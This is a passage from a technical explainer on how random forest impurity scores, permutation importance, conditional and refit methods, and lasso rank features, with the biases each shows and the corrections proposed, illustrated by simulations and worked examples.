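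Strobl and colleagues recommend a different kind of forest, available in R as *cforest*. At each node, it runs a significance test that accounts for the number of categories on every candidate feature, then splits on the feature with the smallest p-value.

This alone did not remove the bias. Forests usually train each tree on a bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement, so some cases appear twice or more and others not at all. The duplicates exaggerate chance associations, especially in small categories. The preference for features with many categories disappeared only when the team drew 63.2 percent of the cases without replacement. Permutation importance from this forest then ranked the informative feature first in 37 percent of runs with the weak signal and 99 percent with the strong one. However, *cforest* is slower, taking about 5 seconds on a real dataset of 876 cases, compared with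 about 0.2 seconds for an ordinary forest.

A larger sample makes the problem worse for uninformative features, as Li and Melikechi (2026) prove in *Just Add Noise*. For a yes-or-no feature, the impurity decrease from a noise split, multiplied by the number of cases, keeps roughly the same distribution however large the sample. For a continuous feature, it is the maximum over $n-1$ possible splits and grows without limit, though very slowly. As the sample grows, the probability that the first split uses a continuous feature therefore tends to 1. If depth is limited and every node that splits contains at least a fixed share of the cases, continuous features end up with all of the importance.

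That result concerns datasets in which no feature is informative. A categorical feature with a real effect can still be chosen for splits, especially in large samples.

### Scoring on the training data

Mean decrease in impurity (MDI) uses the same cases to choose a split and to measure how much the split reduces impurity. The measured decrease is never negative, so decreases that occur by chance add up instead of cancelling out.

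Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, rewrite the score in a way that makes the problem visible. A case's predicted value changes at each split on its way down the tree. Let $f_j(x_i)$ be the sum of the changes for case $i$ at splits on feature $X_j$. For a single tree, the MDI is then

$$\mathrm{MDI}(X_j)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f_j(x_i)\,y_i .$$

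In the ten-case tree, the node that B splits holds five cases with target 1 and one with target 0, so it predicts their average, $5/6$. The split raises the prediction to 1 for the five cases and lowers it to 0 for the other. Therefore $f_B$ is $1/6$ for each of the five, $-5/6$ for the other and 0 for the four cases that never reach the node. The formula gives $(5\times\tfrac16\times1-\tfrac56\times0)/10=0.083$, as before.

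The target values enter this sum twice, directly as $y_i$ and indirectly through $f_j$, which the tree built from them. The correction, MDI-oob, computes the same average on the out-of-bag cases, the roughly 37 percent that a tree's bootstrap sample leaves out. If B is noise, the target values of these cases are unrelated to the side of the split they fall on, so positive and negative changes tend to cancel and the score is close to zero.

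A correction has to keep the predictions that the tree learned and test them against new target values. Recomputing the impurity decrease at each node on the out-of-bag cases hardly helps, because the recomputed decrease is also almost always positive.

### Deep trees

Since no split can lower a feature's score, every extra level of a tree adds importance or leaves it unchanged. Li and colleagues give a bound on the amount that goes to noise. Suppose the noise features are independent of each other and of the relevant features. In trees with maximum depth $d$ and at least $m$ cases in every final group, the expected total MDI of all the noise features is at most

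$$C\,\frac{d\,\ln(np)}{m},$$

with $n$ cases, $p$ features and a constant $C$. The number of features matters little because it appears inside a logarithm. The size of the final groups matters a lot, since doubling $m$ halves the bound. If all the features are categorical with a limited number of categories, $\ln(np)$ becomes $\ln p$, in line with the advantage that continuous noise gets from its extra split points.

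The paper suggests that final groups larger than about $\sqrt n$ should keep the importance of noise very small. That would mean at least 32 cases per group in a sample of 1,000. In a simulation with 200 cases and the same five kinds of feature as in the 2007 study, the MDI of the noise features fell sharply as the minimum group size rose from 1 to 50.

Scornet shows that, on a tree's training data, the features' MDI scores add up to the variance of the target minus the tree's mean squared error. A fully grown tree has no training error, so its scores add up to the entire variance, including noise. In the running example, they add up to 2.64, although the features can explain only 1.64. The extra 1 must go to some of the features, and $X_4$ will get part of it. Scornet warns that "MDI must not be computed using fully grown trees."

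An analyst who wants deep trees for prediction can fit a second forest, with more samples in each leaf, just for the ranking.

### Where the noise goes

Li and Melikechi work out which features receive the surplus when some are continuous and others categorical. Their example is $Y=X+Z+\varepsilon$, where $X$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are standard normal, $Z$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and all three are independent. $X$ and $Z$ each add 1 to the variance of $Y$, so a fair score would be equal for both.

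The best single split on $X$ is at zero and lowers the variance by $2/\pi\approx0.64$. Splitting on $Z$ lowers it by 1, so in a large sample the tree splits on $Z$ first. $Z$ is then constant within each child, so every later split is on $X$. In a fully grown tree, these splits remove all the remaining variance, 1 from $X$ and 1 from the noise. $X$ therefore gets 2/3 of the total importance and $Z$ gets 1/3. These shares are the limits for an infinite sample, so more data will not change them.

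The remedy is to make $Z$ continuous as well. Before fitting the forest, the analyst jitters every categorical feature by adding a small random number to each value. Li and Melikechi draw these numbers uniformly between $-0.0001$ and $0.0001$. If the categories have whole-number codes, any jitter smaller than 0.5 keeps them distinct, and its exact size makes almost no difference to the results. The tree can then keep splitting $Z$ after the first split, and these later splits fit their share of the noise. The importances of both features converge to 1/2.

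Jittering divides the noise evenly among the features but does not remove it from the scores. The scores are still shares of a total of 3 units, of which only 2 are real. An even split should be enough for ranking, but the scores will still understate how much more important a strong feature is than a useless one. Jittering had almost no effect on prediction error across 51 public datasets.

### How the corrections compare

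Two simulation studies measured the probability that a random informative feature outranks a random uninformative one. Li and Melikechi generated 200 cases with 25 continuous and 25 yes-or-no features, five of each kind informative. Li and colleagues used 1,000 cases and 50 categorical features with 2 to 51 levels. They picked the five informative features from the ten with the fewest levels, which is the hardest setting for MDI. The figures below are for a linear target with independent features in the first study and a yes-or-no target in the second.

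| Score | Continuous and yes-or-no features | 2 to 51 levels, final groups of 1 or more | 2 to 51 levels, final groups of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| MDI, jittered once | 0.94 | – | – |
| MDI, jittered anew for each tree | 0.96 | – | – |
| MDI-oob | – | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| UFI, another out-of-bag correction | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Impurity decrease recomputed out of bag | – | 0.18 | 0.60 |
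| *cforest* | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Permutation importance | – | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Uncorrected MDI scored 0.12, which is far worse than guessing. In deep trees, a noise feature with many levels nearly always outranked an informative feature with few. Larger final groups alone raised the score to 0.63, which supports the argument about depth, but the out-of-bag corrections did better. Permutation importance probably did poorly because the signal was weak and the forest predicted so badly that shuffling an informative feature made little difference.

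Jittering and MDI-oob were not tested in the same simulation, but UFI was tested alongside each. It performed about as well as MDI-oob and slightly worse than jittering, which suggests that jittering is at least as good as MDI-oob. But each team's own method performed best in its own simulation, and the differences among the leading corrections were small. A better reason to prefer jittering is that it works with any software and takes a line or two of code. Jittering did not improve XGBoost's ranking (0.84 with jittering, 0.86 without), possibly because XGBoost's trees are fairly shallow by default.

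The bias can lower the rank of a useful feature in real data. Li and Melikechi ranked 425 features of 306 patients with bladder cancer by how well they predicted survival 18 months after diagnosis. All but two were continuous measurements of microRNA, small molecules that regulate genes. One of the other two was cancer stage, recorded at three levels, which doctors have long known to predict survival. Over 50 random seeds, the median rank of stage was 36 with ordinary MDI, 40.5 with *cforest*, 2.5 with UFI and 1 with jittering. The weak result for *cforest* is a reason for caution about its good performance in simulations.

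The team also added a shuffled copy of every feature to seven public datasets, so half the features were certain to be useless. They selected features with a procedure meant to keep the share of false selections to 10 percent. Using ordinary MDI, they selected between 4 and 15 shuffled copies on average in six of the seven datasets, and most of these copies were continuous. With jittering, the average was never above 0.2.

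Switching from MDI to SHAP does not avoid the problem. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats SHAP scores from forests as subject to a similar bias towards features with many levels, and compares several corrections. In a simulation modelled on the one with 2 to 51 levels, but with 2,000 cases, ordinary SHAP scored 0.82 on the same measure, an out-of-bag version 0.85, the paper's own correction 0.83 and a third correction 0.79. These are averages over only five repetitions, so the order could easily change.

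Computing SHAP on held-out test data, as the nanoparticle study did, is not enough to remove this bias. SHAP divides the model's predictions among the features without comparing those predictions to the target, so a feature that the trees used to fit noise still gets credit for changing the predictions for new cases. Forest MDI and forest SHAP can therefore favour the same uninformative features in a consensus ranking. Mutual information estimated by plain counting will also favour those with many categories, so averaging the three would leave much of the error in place.

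## Ranking features by permutation

Unlike SHAP, permutation importance credits a feature only for making a model's predictions more accurate. The procedure works with any fitted model:

1. Compute the model's error on a set of cases.
2. Shuffle the column of feature $X_j$, so that each case gets the value of a randomly chosen case, and leave all other columns alone.
3. Compute the error again without refitting the model. The increase is the importance of $X_j$.

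As a formula,

$$\mathrm{PI}(X_j)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[L\big(y_i,\hat f(x_i^{\pi})\big)-L\big(y_i,\hat f(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat f$ is the fitted model, $L$ is the error for one case, such as the squared error, and $x_i^{\pi}$ is case $i$ with its shuffled value of $X_j$. The result varies from one shuffle to the next, so Burk and colleagues advise averaging over several.

### Training, out-of-bag or test data

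The choice of cases in step 1 strongly affects the scores. A fully grown tree makes no errors on its training data, so shuffling a feature there can only add errors, and nearly every noise feature that the tree splits on gets a positive score.

On test data, a noise feature has an average permutation score of zero if it is unrelated to both the target and the other features. Shuffling its column then leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the expected error stays the same however the model uses the feature. Individual scores still vary around zero, especially for features with many categories.

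Random forests do not need a separate test set for permutation importance. Each tree predicts its own out-of-bag cases before and after the feature is shuffled, and the importance is the average increase in error over all trees. The tree was not trained on these cases, so this method also avoids the training-data bias. But the score measures the errors of single trees, not of the whole forest, so its size is not comparable with that of a test-data score.

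### The score for a known function

For a linear function, the score has a simple form. If $X_j$ has coefficient $\beta_j$ and $X_j'$ is the shuffled value, the prediction changes by $\beta_j(X_j'-X_j)$. When the function is the true one, the remaining error is pure noise, unrelated to this change. The squared error therefore rises by the average square of the change:

$$\mathrm{PI}(X_j)=\beta_j^2\,\mathbb E\big[(X_j'-X_j)^2\big]=2\,\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j).$$

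The factor of 2 appears because the original and permuted values both vary. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the same formula for a least-squares regression evaluated on its training data, with the estimated coefficients in place of the true ones.

For the true function of the running example, the scores of $X_1$ to $X_4$ are 2, 0, 1.28 and 0. The formula does not include correlation, so $X_1$ keeps its full score even though it is correlated with $X_2$. Shuffling $X_1$ raises the error from 1 to 3, which is worse than the 2.64 from predicting the average of $Y$ for every case. The score therefore measures more than lost information, since the model still uses the shuffled values as if they were correct.

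The proxy scores zero, although it predicts $Y$ on its own. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) generalise this to dispute a common view, held by Ewald and colleagues among others, that permutation importance can detect only marginal association. If the noise is additive, the best possible predictor does not depend on a feature that adds nothing to the others, so shuffling that feature does not worsen its predictions. A feature can also score highly without any marginal association. In the two-coin example, shuffling either coin makes the perfect predictor wrong half the time.

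That argument applies to the best possible predictor. A fitted model has to learn to ignore the proxy, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that this mostly works in experiments with many kinds of model. It can fail badly when the correlation is strong and data are limited.

### Combinations that do not occur in the data

Shuffling a feature breaks its links with the other features as well as with the target. In the running example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ by more than 1.5 in fewer than one case in a thousand. After either one is shuffled, they differ by that much in 29 percent of cases. A training set of a few hundred cases probably contains no such combination, so the model must extrapolate.

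Shuffling a feature can produce combinations of values that are impossible, not merely rare. Hooker and colleagues point out that if a model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In gamma-ray astronomy, *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes a density feature computed from the size, width and length of an image. Shuffling any one of these four features produces examples whose density doesn't match their size, width and length.

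Hooker and colleagues show what a random forest does in these regions. They generated 200 cases in which the target was $x_1$ plus a little noise. A second feature, $x_2$, had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$ but no effect on the target. Where there were data, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$. Where $x_1$ was high and $x_2$ low, there were almost no data, and each tree predicted the average target of the training cases in the same leaf. In some trees these cases had a high $x_1$, and in others a low $x_2$. The forest's predictions in that region therefore depended on both features, and shuffling $x_2$ raised the error even though $x_2$ was irrelevant.

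Their main experiment had ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The coefficients were 1 for $x_1$ to $x_5$, then 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for $x_6$ to $x_{10}$. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ could be correlated. With 2,000 observations and no correlation, a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network all ranked the features in the order of their coefficients.

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance still ranked the features by coefficient size for the linear regression. For the forest and the neural network, it moved $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. An analyst who selected only the top few features could keep two near-copies and drop a stronger predictor.

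More data helped only when the correlation was weak. Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000 observations. In small samples, even a modest correlation ranked the pair above $x_3$ to $x_5$. This error disappeared in larger samples, but at high correlations the pair still ranked too high with 5,000 observations.

The size of the error depends on how the model extrapolates, not only on whether it is flexible. When Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, this time only the forest inflated the pair's importance. Their neural network explained about 99 percent of the variance in new data, against 85 percent for the forest. The network had presumably learned the linear trend well enough to continue it into the empty regions.

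An analyst can check for the problem without computing a second set of scores. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) adds a random feature to the data before fitting a forest, then measures how far each shuffled case lies from the training cases in the same leaves. If shuffling a real feature produces larger distances than shuffling the random one, the real feature's importance score is suspect. In the paper's simulations, the test flagged features with a correlation of 0.75, while at 0.25 both the distances and the inflation were small. The test works poorly with many features because distances in high dimensions all become similar.

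### When a partner stands in

Correlation can also make a score too low. Suppose that a model spreads the weight of $X_1$ equally over $X_1$ and its proxy, so that it predicts

$$\hat f=0.5\,X_1+0.5\,X_2+0.8\,X_3 .$$

This model's average squared error is 1.05, barely above the minimum of 1, so it would be hard to distinguish from the true function by accuracy alone. But shuffling $X_1$ now raises the error by only 0.55, and shuffling $X_2$ raises it by 0.45, while $X_3$ still scores 1.28 and takes first place. $X_1$ and $X_2$ score low because when the analyst shuffles one, the other still supplies half of the signal. Poor extrapolation is not the cause, since the model is linear.

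If $k$ near-identical features share one coefficient equally, each gets about $1/k^2$ of the score that a single feature would have had, or about 1 percent for ten copies. But the scores don't fall to zero just because the copies become more alike. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes this point about a model that uses two correlated features, where the importance of each need not vanish as their correlation approaches 1.

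Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this effect masking in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*. They trained a forest to distinguish three types of wheat from seven measurements of the kernels. Compactness scored almost zero, although it helps to distinguish the types on its own. It is a function of area and perimeter, which the forest also had. Zhou and colleagues regard the low score as a mistake and correct it by removing the correlated features first. That is reasonable for measuring marginal association, but a score near zero seems right as a measure of conditional association.

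Inflation seems more likely when correlated features each affect the target and the model extrapolates poorly, and masking when many features share a single effect. In the ten-feature experiment, both correlated features had effects of their own, so the forest relied heavily on both and then extrapolated badly when either was shuffled. In the wheat data, several features carried much the same information. Both errors can occur in one dataset. A forest fitted to the running example may overrate $X_2$, which should score zero, and underrate $X_1$.

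### Shuffling among similar cases

One remedy for extrapolation is to shuffle a feature only among cases that have similar values of the remaining features. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues introduced this as conditional permutation importance in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008). They argued that ordinary shuffling gives $X_j$ a positive score if it is related to the target or merely to the other features, and only its relation to the target is of interest.

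For each tree, their algorithm takes the features that correlate with $X_j$ and collects the thresholds at which the tree splits on them. It cuts the whole dataset at every threshold to form a grid of cells. It then shuffles $X_j$ within each cell and records how much the tree's out-of-bag accuracy falls.

Strobl and colleagues tested conditional permutation importance on twelve features, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with each other. Ordinary permutation importance gave the two correlated features with the largest coefficients far higher scores than two independent features with coefficients of the same size. The conditional version gave both pairs about equal scores. It still scored a correlated feature with no effect higher than an independent one with no effect, but the gap was much smaller.

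The equal scores look like a success, but they are not what exact conditioning would give. For a linear function, the exact conditional score is

$$2\,\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j\mid\text{other features}),$$

which counts only the variation in $X_j$ that the other features cannot predict. In this simulation, that was 13 percent of the variance of each correlated feature, so the correlated pair should have scored far below the independent pair. The grid was probably too coarse to hold the other features fixed, and some of the inflation remained and offset the discount.

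Newer versions avoid the grid by predicting $X_j$ from the other features and adding a randomly drawn prediction error to each prediction (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025, *Disentangled Feature Importance*). This works if the size of the prediction errors does not depend on the other features, which is true of Gaussian data but not in general. Burk and colleagues describe an intermediate method, relative feature importance, in which the analyst chooses which features to hold fixed. Holding none fixed gives ordinary permutation importance, and holding all fixed gives the conditional version.

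In the running example, 19 percent of the variance of $X_1$ remains once $X_2$ is known. The exact conditional score of $X_1$ is therefore 0.38, compared with 1.28 for $X_3$ and zero for the other two features.

Conditional scores also have some protection against modelling mistakes. Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that a feature that adds nothing will score zero if either the prediction model or the model that generates the replacement values is right. If the prediction model ignores $X_2$, shuffling $X_2$ cannot change its error. If the prediction model wrongly uses $X_2$ but the replacement values have the right distribution given $X_1$, the new data have the same distribution as the old, so the average error stays the same.

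### Dropping the feature and refitting

Drop-and-refit importance, the leave-one-covariate-out method from the bicycle example, creates no artificial cases. If you drop $X_1$ from the running example, the new model can use $X_2$ to recover 81 percent of the variance of $X_1$, so the error rises by only 0.19.

This drop-and-refit score is exactly half the conditional score, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues show it always is with squared error and the best possible predictors. In theory, the two methods therefore produce the same ranking, although the conditional method reuses a single model and drop-and-refit requires refitting.

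| Feature | Shuffled, true function | Shuffled, weight shared with the proxy | Conditional shuffle, true function | Dropped, best model refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 2 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| $X_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice between refitting and conditional shuffling is mostly practical. Refitting requires training one extra model of the target for every feature, which takes a lot of computation with hundreds of features. Conditional shuffling requires a good model of each feature given the others, which may be the harder task if the features are related in complicated ways.

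A third option is to shuffle the feature in the training data and then refit the model. Hooker and colleagues did this on hourly bicycle rental data with 14 features. Temperature looked important in the ordinary out-of-bag ranking but quite unimportant after refitting, presumably because other features could replace it. A screen based on the ordinary ranking might have kept temperature instead of the year and made later predictions worse.

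Shuffling a feature before refitting can also make significance tests too likely to flag features that add no information. Hooker and colleagues added noise features that each had a correlation of 0.7 with a real feature but no further information about the target. A test at the 5 percent level should have declared them important in about 5 percent of trials. With shuffled replacements, the rate was often much higher, because the test compared correlated noise with uncorrelated noise. With replacements drawn from the conditional distribution, the rate stayed near 5 percent. Hooker and colleagues call conditional replacement with refitting "essentially the gold standard", and it also takes the most work.

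### Restricted permutations

Borgonovo and colleagues try to improve the replacement values without refitting the model. Adding shuffled prediction errors to a feature can produce values outside its possible range, such as a negative percentage. Their first method avoids this in four steps:

1. Replace each feature's values with the values of a standard normal variable that have the same ranks.
2. Predict the transformed feature from the other transformed features.
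3. Shuffle the prediction errors and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the feature's original scale.

The new cases have the same distribution as the original data if the features' dependence is Gaussian after the transformation. The second method uses the same transformation but draws the replacements as knockoffs, artificial features that imitate the correlations of the real ones and contain no extra information about the target.

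In the ten-feature experiment with a correlation of 0.9, both methods came close to the exact conditional scores for the linear regression and the neural network. The forest's scores varied more. The experiment was a favourable test because its features met the Gaussian assumption by design.

A regression on the Boston Housing data, which give house values and 13 features for 506 districts, included products of pairs of features. Under ordinary shuffling, the share of land zoned for large plots ranked first with a score of about 220, more than twice the variance of the house values. The first restricted method cut this score to 0.72, and property tax and access to highways became the most important features. The high score had come from absurd predictions for combinations of features outside the data, where their products can grow very large. A random forest was much less affected, probably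 because it can only predict averages of values it has seen.

The knockoff version gave the same feature a score of 54. If the Gaussian assumption held, both methods would estimate the same quantity, so the 75-fold difference between their scores suggests that the assumption fails for these data. The restricted scores are surely better than 220, but neither is clearly right.

Replacing permutation importance with SHAP does not solve the extrapolation problem, because SHAP's usual implementation also combines values from different cases. In this regression, the SHAP calculation for one house with a predicted value of 6 included a prediction of −1,000.

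### The problem with duplicates

The main objection to conditional and drop-and-refit scores is that they undervalue features that duplicate each other. If a dataset contains two identical copies of its best predictor, removing either one doesn't hurt the model's predictions, so both score zero. An analyst who discards every low-scoring feature would then lose both copies.

Correlation between two features lowers their conditional scores well before the features are identical. In the ten-feature experiment, the exact conditional score of $x_1$ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as its correlation with $x_2$ rises from 0 to 0.9. This puts it below $x_7$, which has half the coefficient of $x_1$ and scores 0.044. In the running example, $X_1$ drops below $X_3$ once its correlation with the proxy exceeds 0.6.

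Hooker and colleagues accept this because they consider extrapolation the worse fault. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider understating a feature's importance "just as concerning". They want a feature's score in an additive model to depend only on that feature's own term, especially if someone might later control correlated features separately. Their method changes one feature at a time by small amounts, which keeps the cases close to real data. It then adds up the resulting changes in prediction along paths through the data and takes the variance of this accumulated effect as the feature's importance. For the true function of the running example, the importances are 1, 0, 0.64 and 0, the same order as ordinary shuffling gives.

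The details of such a method can change the ranking. Borgonovo and colleagues tested two other scores based on accumulated local effects, and one of them ranked the ten features wrongly. The approach also takes the fitted model as given, so if the model has spread the weight of $X_1$ over its proxy, Zhu and Apley's score will assign importance to the proxy too.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no feature exactly duplicates another, and suggest removing duplicates before computing scores. For features that merely overlap, such as the number of rooms and the floor area of a house, they argue that lowering the scores makes sense when measuring what each feature adds, but not when listing useful predictors.

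Foote and Krizanc's simulations show how much ordinary and conditional permutation importance can differ. In one simulation, eight features had equal coefficients. Six of them formed two correlated groups of three, and the other two were independent. Ordinary importance ranked the independent features last, while conditional importance ranked them first. Judged by the coefficients, all eight should have tied, but Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional ranking as correct.

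To tell a duplicate from a useless feature, Hooker and colleagues recommend removing correlated features together and refitting. In the running example, dropping $X_1$ alone raises the error by 0.19, and dropping $X_2$ alone does not raise it, but dropping both raises it by 1.

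## Ranking features by L1-regularised regression

Drop-and-refit importance needs a new model for every feature. Lasso drops features while it fits a single linear model. It chooses an intercept $b_0$ and coefficients $b_j$ that minimise half the mean squared error plus a penalty on the coefficients' absolute size:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(y_i-b_0-\sum_j x_{ij}b_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|b_j| .$$

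The analyst sets the penalty strength $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is zero, the result is ordinary linear regression. As $\lambda$ increases, more coefficients become exactly zero.

For a yes-or-no target coded as 1 and 0, penalised logistic regression replaces the squared error with the average negative log-likelihood:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ln\big(1+e^{\eta_i}\big)-y_i\,\eta_i\Big]+\lambda\sum_j|b_j| ,\qquad \eta_i=b_0+\sum_j x_{ij}b_j .$$

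Here $\eta_i$ is the predicted log-odds that the target is 1. The default settings of *LogisticRegression* in Python's scikit-learn do not fit this model. Since version 1.8, the *l1_ratio* option has determined the penalty, and its default of 0 gives ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients and sets none to zero.

### Why coefficients become exactly zero

Suppose a feature's coefficient is zero and we raise it by a small amount $\delta$. The loss, half the mean squared error, falls by about $\delta$ times the covariance between the feature and the residual, which is the part of the target that the model has not explained. The penalty rises by $\lambda\delta$, so the change lowers the total only if the covariance is larger than $\lambda$. Negative changes work the same way, so a feature stays out of the model while its covariance with the residual is between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$.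 In logistic regression, the residual is the target minus the predicted probability.

If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the problem splits into a separate one for each coefficient, as Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, explain. The solution is soft-thresholding:

$$\hat b_j=\operatorname{sign}(z_j)\,\max(|z_j|-\lambda,\,0),$$

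where $z_j$ is the ordinary least-squares coefficient. Coefficients above $\lambda$ shrink by $\lambda$, and smaller ones become zero.

In the running example, with a penalty of 0.1 and unlimited data, the coefficient of $X_1$ shrinks from 1 to 0.9 and that of $X_3$ from 0.8 to 0.7, leaving a residual of $0.1X_1+0.1X_3+\varepsilon$. The proxy $X_2$ has a covariance of 0.09 with this residual, just below the penalty, so its coefficient is 0. $X_4$ has no covariance with the residual, so its coefficient is also 0.

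### Three rankings from one method

There are three common ways to turn lasso into a ranking:

- Fit it at one penalty and sort the features by the absolute size of their coefficients.
- Start with a penalty so high that every coefficient is zero, lower it gradually, and rank the features by when they enter the model. The resulting sequence of models is the lasso path.
- Refit it on many random subsamples and rank the features by selection frequency, the share of subsamples in which the coefficient is not zero.

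In the running example they give these scores:

| Feature | Coefficient at penalty 0.1 | Penalty at which it enters | Chance of selection in 60 random rows, penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.9 | 1 | nearly 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | never | about 0.43 |
| $X_3$ | 0.7 | 0.8 | nearly 1 |
| $X_4$ | 0 | never | about 0.43 |

The first two columns are for unlimited data and the last is for small samples, where $X_2$ and $X_4$ often covary with the residual enough by chance to enter the model. Selection frequency separates the relevant features from the others but cannot rank $X_1$ against $X_3$, because lasso selects both almost every time.

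A coefficient in a linear model describes a feature's relation to the target with the other features held constant, as scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* explains. Drop-and-refit importance is a different measure of conditional association, and it puts $X_3$ (0.64) far ahead of $X_1$ (0.19). Unlike the coefficient, which is a slope, it accounts for how little $X_1$ varies once $X_2$ is known.

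The first feature to enter the model is always the one with the largest covariance with the target, because the residual is the target itself while the model is empty. The order in which later features enter depends on the features already in the model.

The two rankings can differ a lot on real data. In *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression*, Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008) followed the lasso path for 442 diabetes patients with ten features. Body mass index entered first. Two blood measurements with a correlation of 0.90 entered seventh and ninth, but their coefficients then grew quickly in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. These measurements rank low by order of entry and much higher by coefficient size at a small penalty.

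### Scale, categories and curves

The penalty applies to coefficients, and a coefficient depends on the feature's unit of measurement. If the analyst records $X_3$ in a unit ten times larger, its values become ten times smaller and its covariance with the target falls from 0.8 to 0.08. With a penalty of 0.1, lasso now drops it, though the data contain the same information.

Analysts usually standardise the features to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Other scaling methods can produce a different ranking. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) compares standardising with dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. On four real datasets, the two methods produced different sets of first five features to enter the model. In one dataset, the five features with the largest coefficients after standardising all had coefficients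 of zero under the other method.

Standardising also makes lasso more likely to drop rare yes-or-no features. Suppose such a feature raises the target by 0.5 and is independent of the others. If half the cases are yes, its standard deviation is 0.5, so its standardised coefficient is 0.25 and lasso keeps it at a penalty of 0.1. If only 2 percent are yes, the standard deviation is 0.14, the coefficient is 0.07, and lasso drops it. This is reasonable for prediction, since a rare feature explains little of the total variance, but not for finding features with large effects on the few cases that have them. Larsson and Wallin show that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation removes the dependence on rarity but makes the coefficients noisier.

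Features with several unordered categories need a numerical code. The usual dummy coding uses one category as the reference and creates a yes-or-no column for each of the others. Each coefficient is then a difference from the reference category, so the choice of reference affects what lasso shrinks. For example, if a feature has categories A to D and the target averages 1 in D and 0 in the others, the effect takes one nonzero coefficient to describe when A is the reference but three when D is, which triples the penalty for the same fit.

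Gertheiss and Tutz (2010), in *Sparse modeling of categorial explanatory variables*, conclude that lasso selection of dummy columns is "not really meaningful" when the reference category is arbitrary. Their data on Munich rents included a feature with 25 city districts, any of which could serve as the reference. One remedy is the group lasso, which keeps or drops all of a feature's columns together. The overall size of the feature's coefficients is then a natural score for it.

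A linear model can also miss a strong effect if the effect is nonlinear. For example, a feature that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often has a mutual information of 0.637 nats with a target equal to its square, but a covariance of zero. If the feature is independent of the others, lasso gives it a coefficient of zero at any penalty, even with unlimited data. Adding the squared feature as a new column solves the problem, but the analyst has to suspect the nonlinearity first or add squares for every feature.

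### Features tied at zero

At a typical penalty, many coefficients are zero, so their features tie for last place. Arafat, Tasmin and Poudel (2025) fitted penalised logistic regressions to 178 wines with 13 chemical features, one model for each of three grape varieties. Each model had between seven and nine zero coefficients.

How ties are handled can matter more than the coefficients. If lasso keeps 10 of 1,000 features, the other 990 have coefficients of zero and can all receive rank 11, rank 1,000, or their average position, 505.5. Software that sorts without checking for ties may instead rank them by their column order in the table.

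Ranking features by the order in which they enter the model as the penalty decreases avoids most ties. For this reason, Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *High-dimensional regression in practice*, ranked features by the highest penalty at which they remained in the model. However, software fits the model only at a grid of penalties, so features that enter between the same two grid points still tie. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) breaks these ties by the features' correlations with the residual at the last grid point before they enter.

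The same idea can order the features that never enter the model. In the running example, at penalty 0.1, $X_2$ has a covariance of 0.09 with the residual and $X_4$ has none, so $X_2$ would rank third. However, the covariance of $X_2$ comes entirely from the part of $X_1$ that shrinkage left in the residual, so the tie-break reintroduces some marginal association.

### When lasso can find the right features

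With enough data, one might expect lasso to give nonzero coefficients to exactly the relevant features. Whether it can depends on how the irrelevant features correlate with the relevant ones. Let $S$ be the set of relevant features and $N$ the set of irrelevant ones. The irrepresentable condition is

$$\max_{k\in N}\Big|\operatorname{sign}(\beta_S)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{Sk}\Big|<1 ,$$

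where $\beta_S$ contains the true coefficients of the relevant features, $\Sigma_{SS}$ is their covariance matrix and $\Sigma_{Sk}$ contains their covariances with the irrelevant feature $X_k$.

The condition concerns the linear regressions that predict each irrelevant feature from the relevant ones. If we reverse the sign of each coefficient whose feature has a negative effect on the target, the coefficients in every regression must sum to between −1 and 1. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) proves that this condition is sufficient and almost necessary for lasso to select the right features in large samples, given a suitable penalty.

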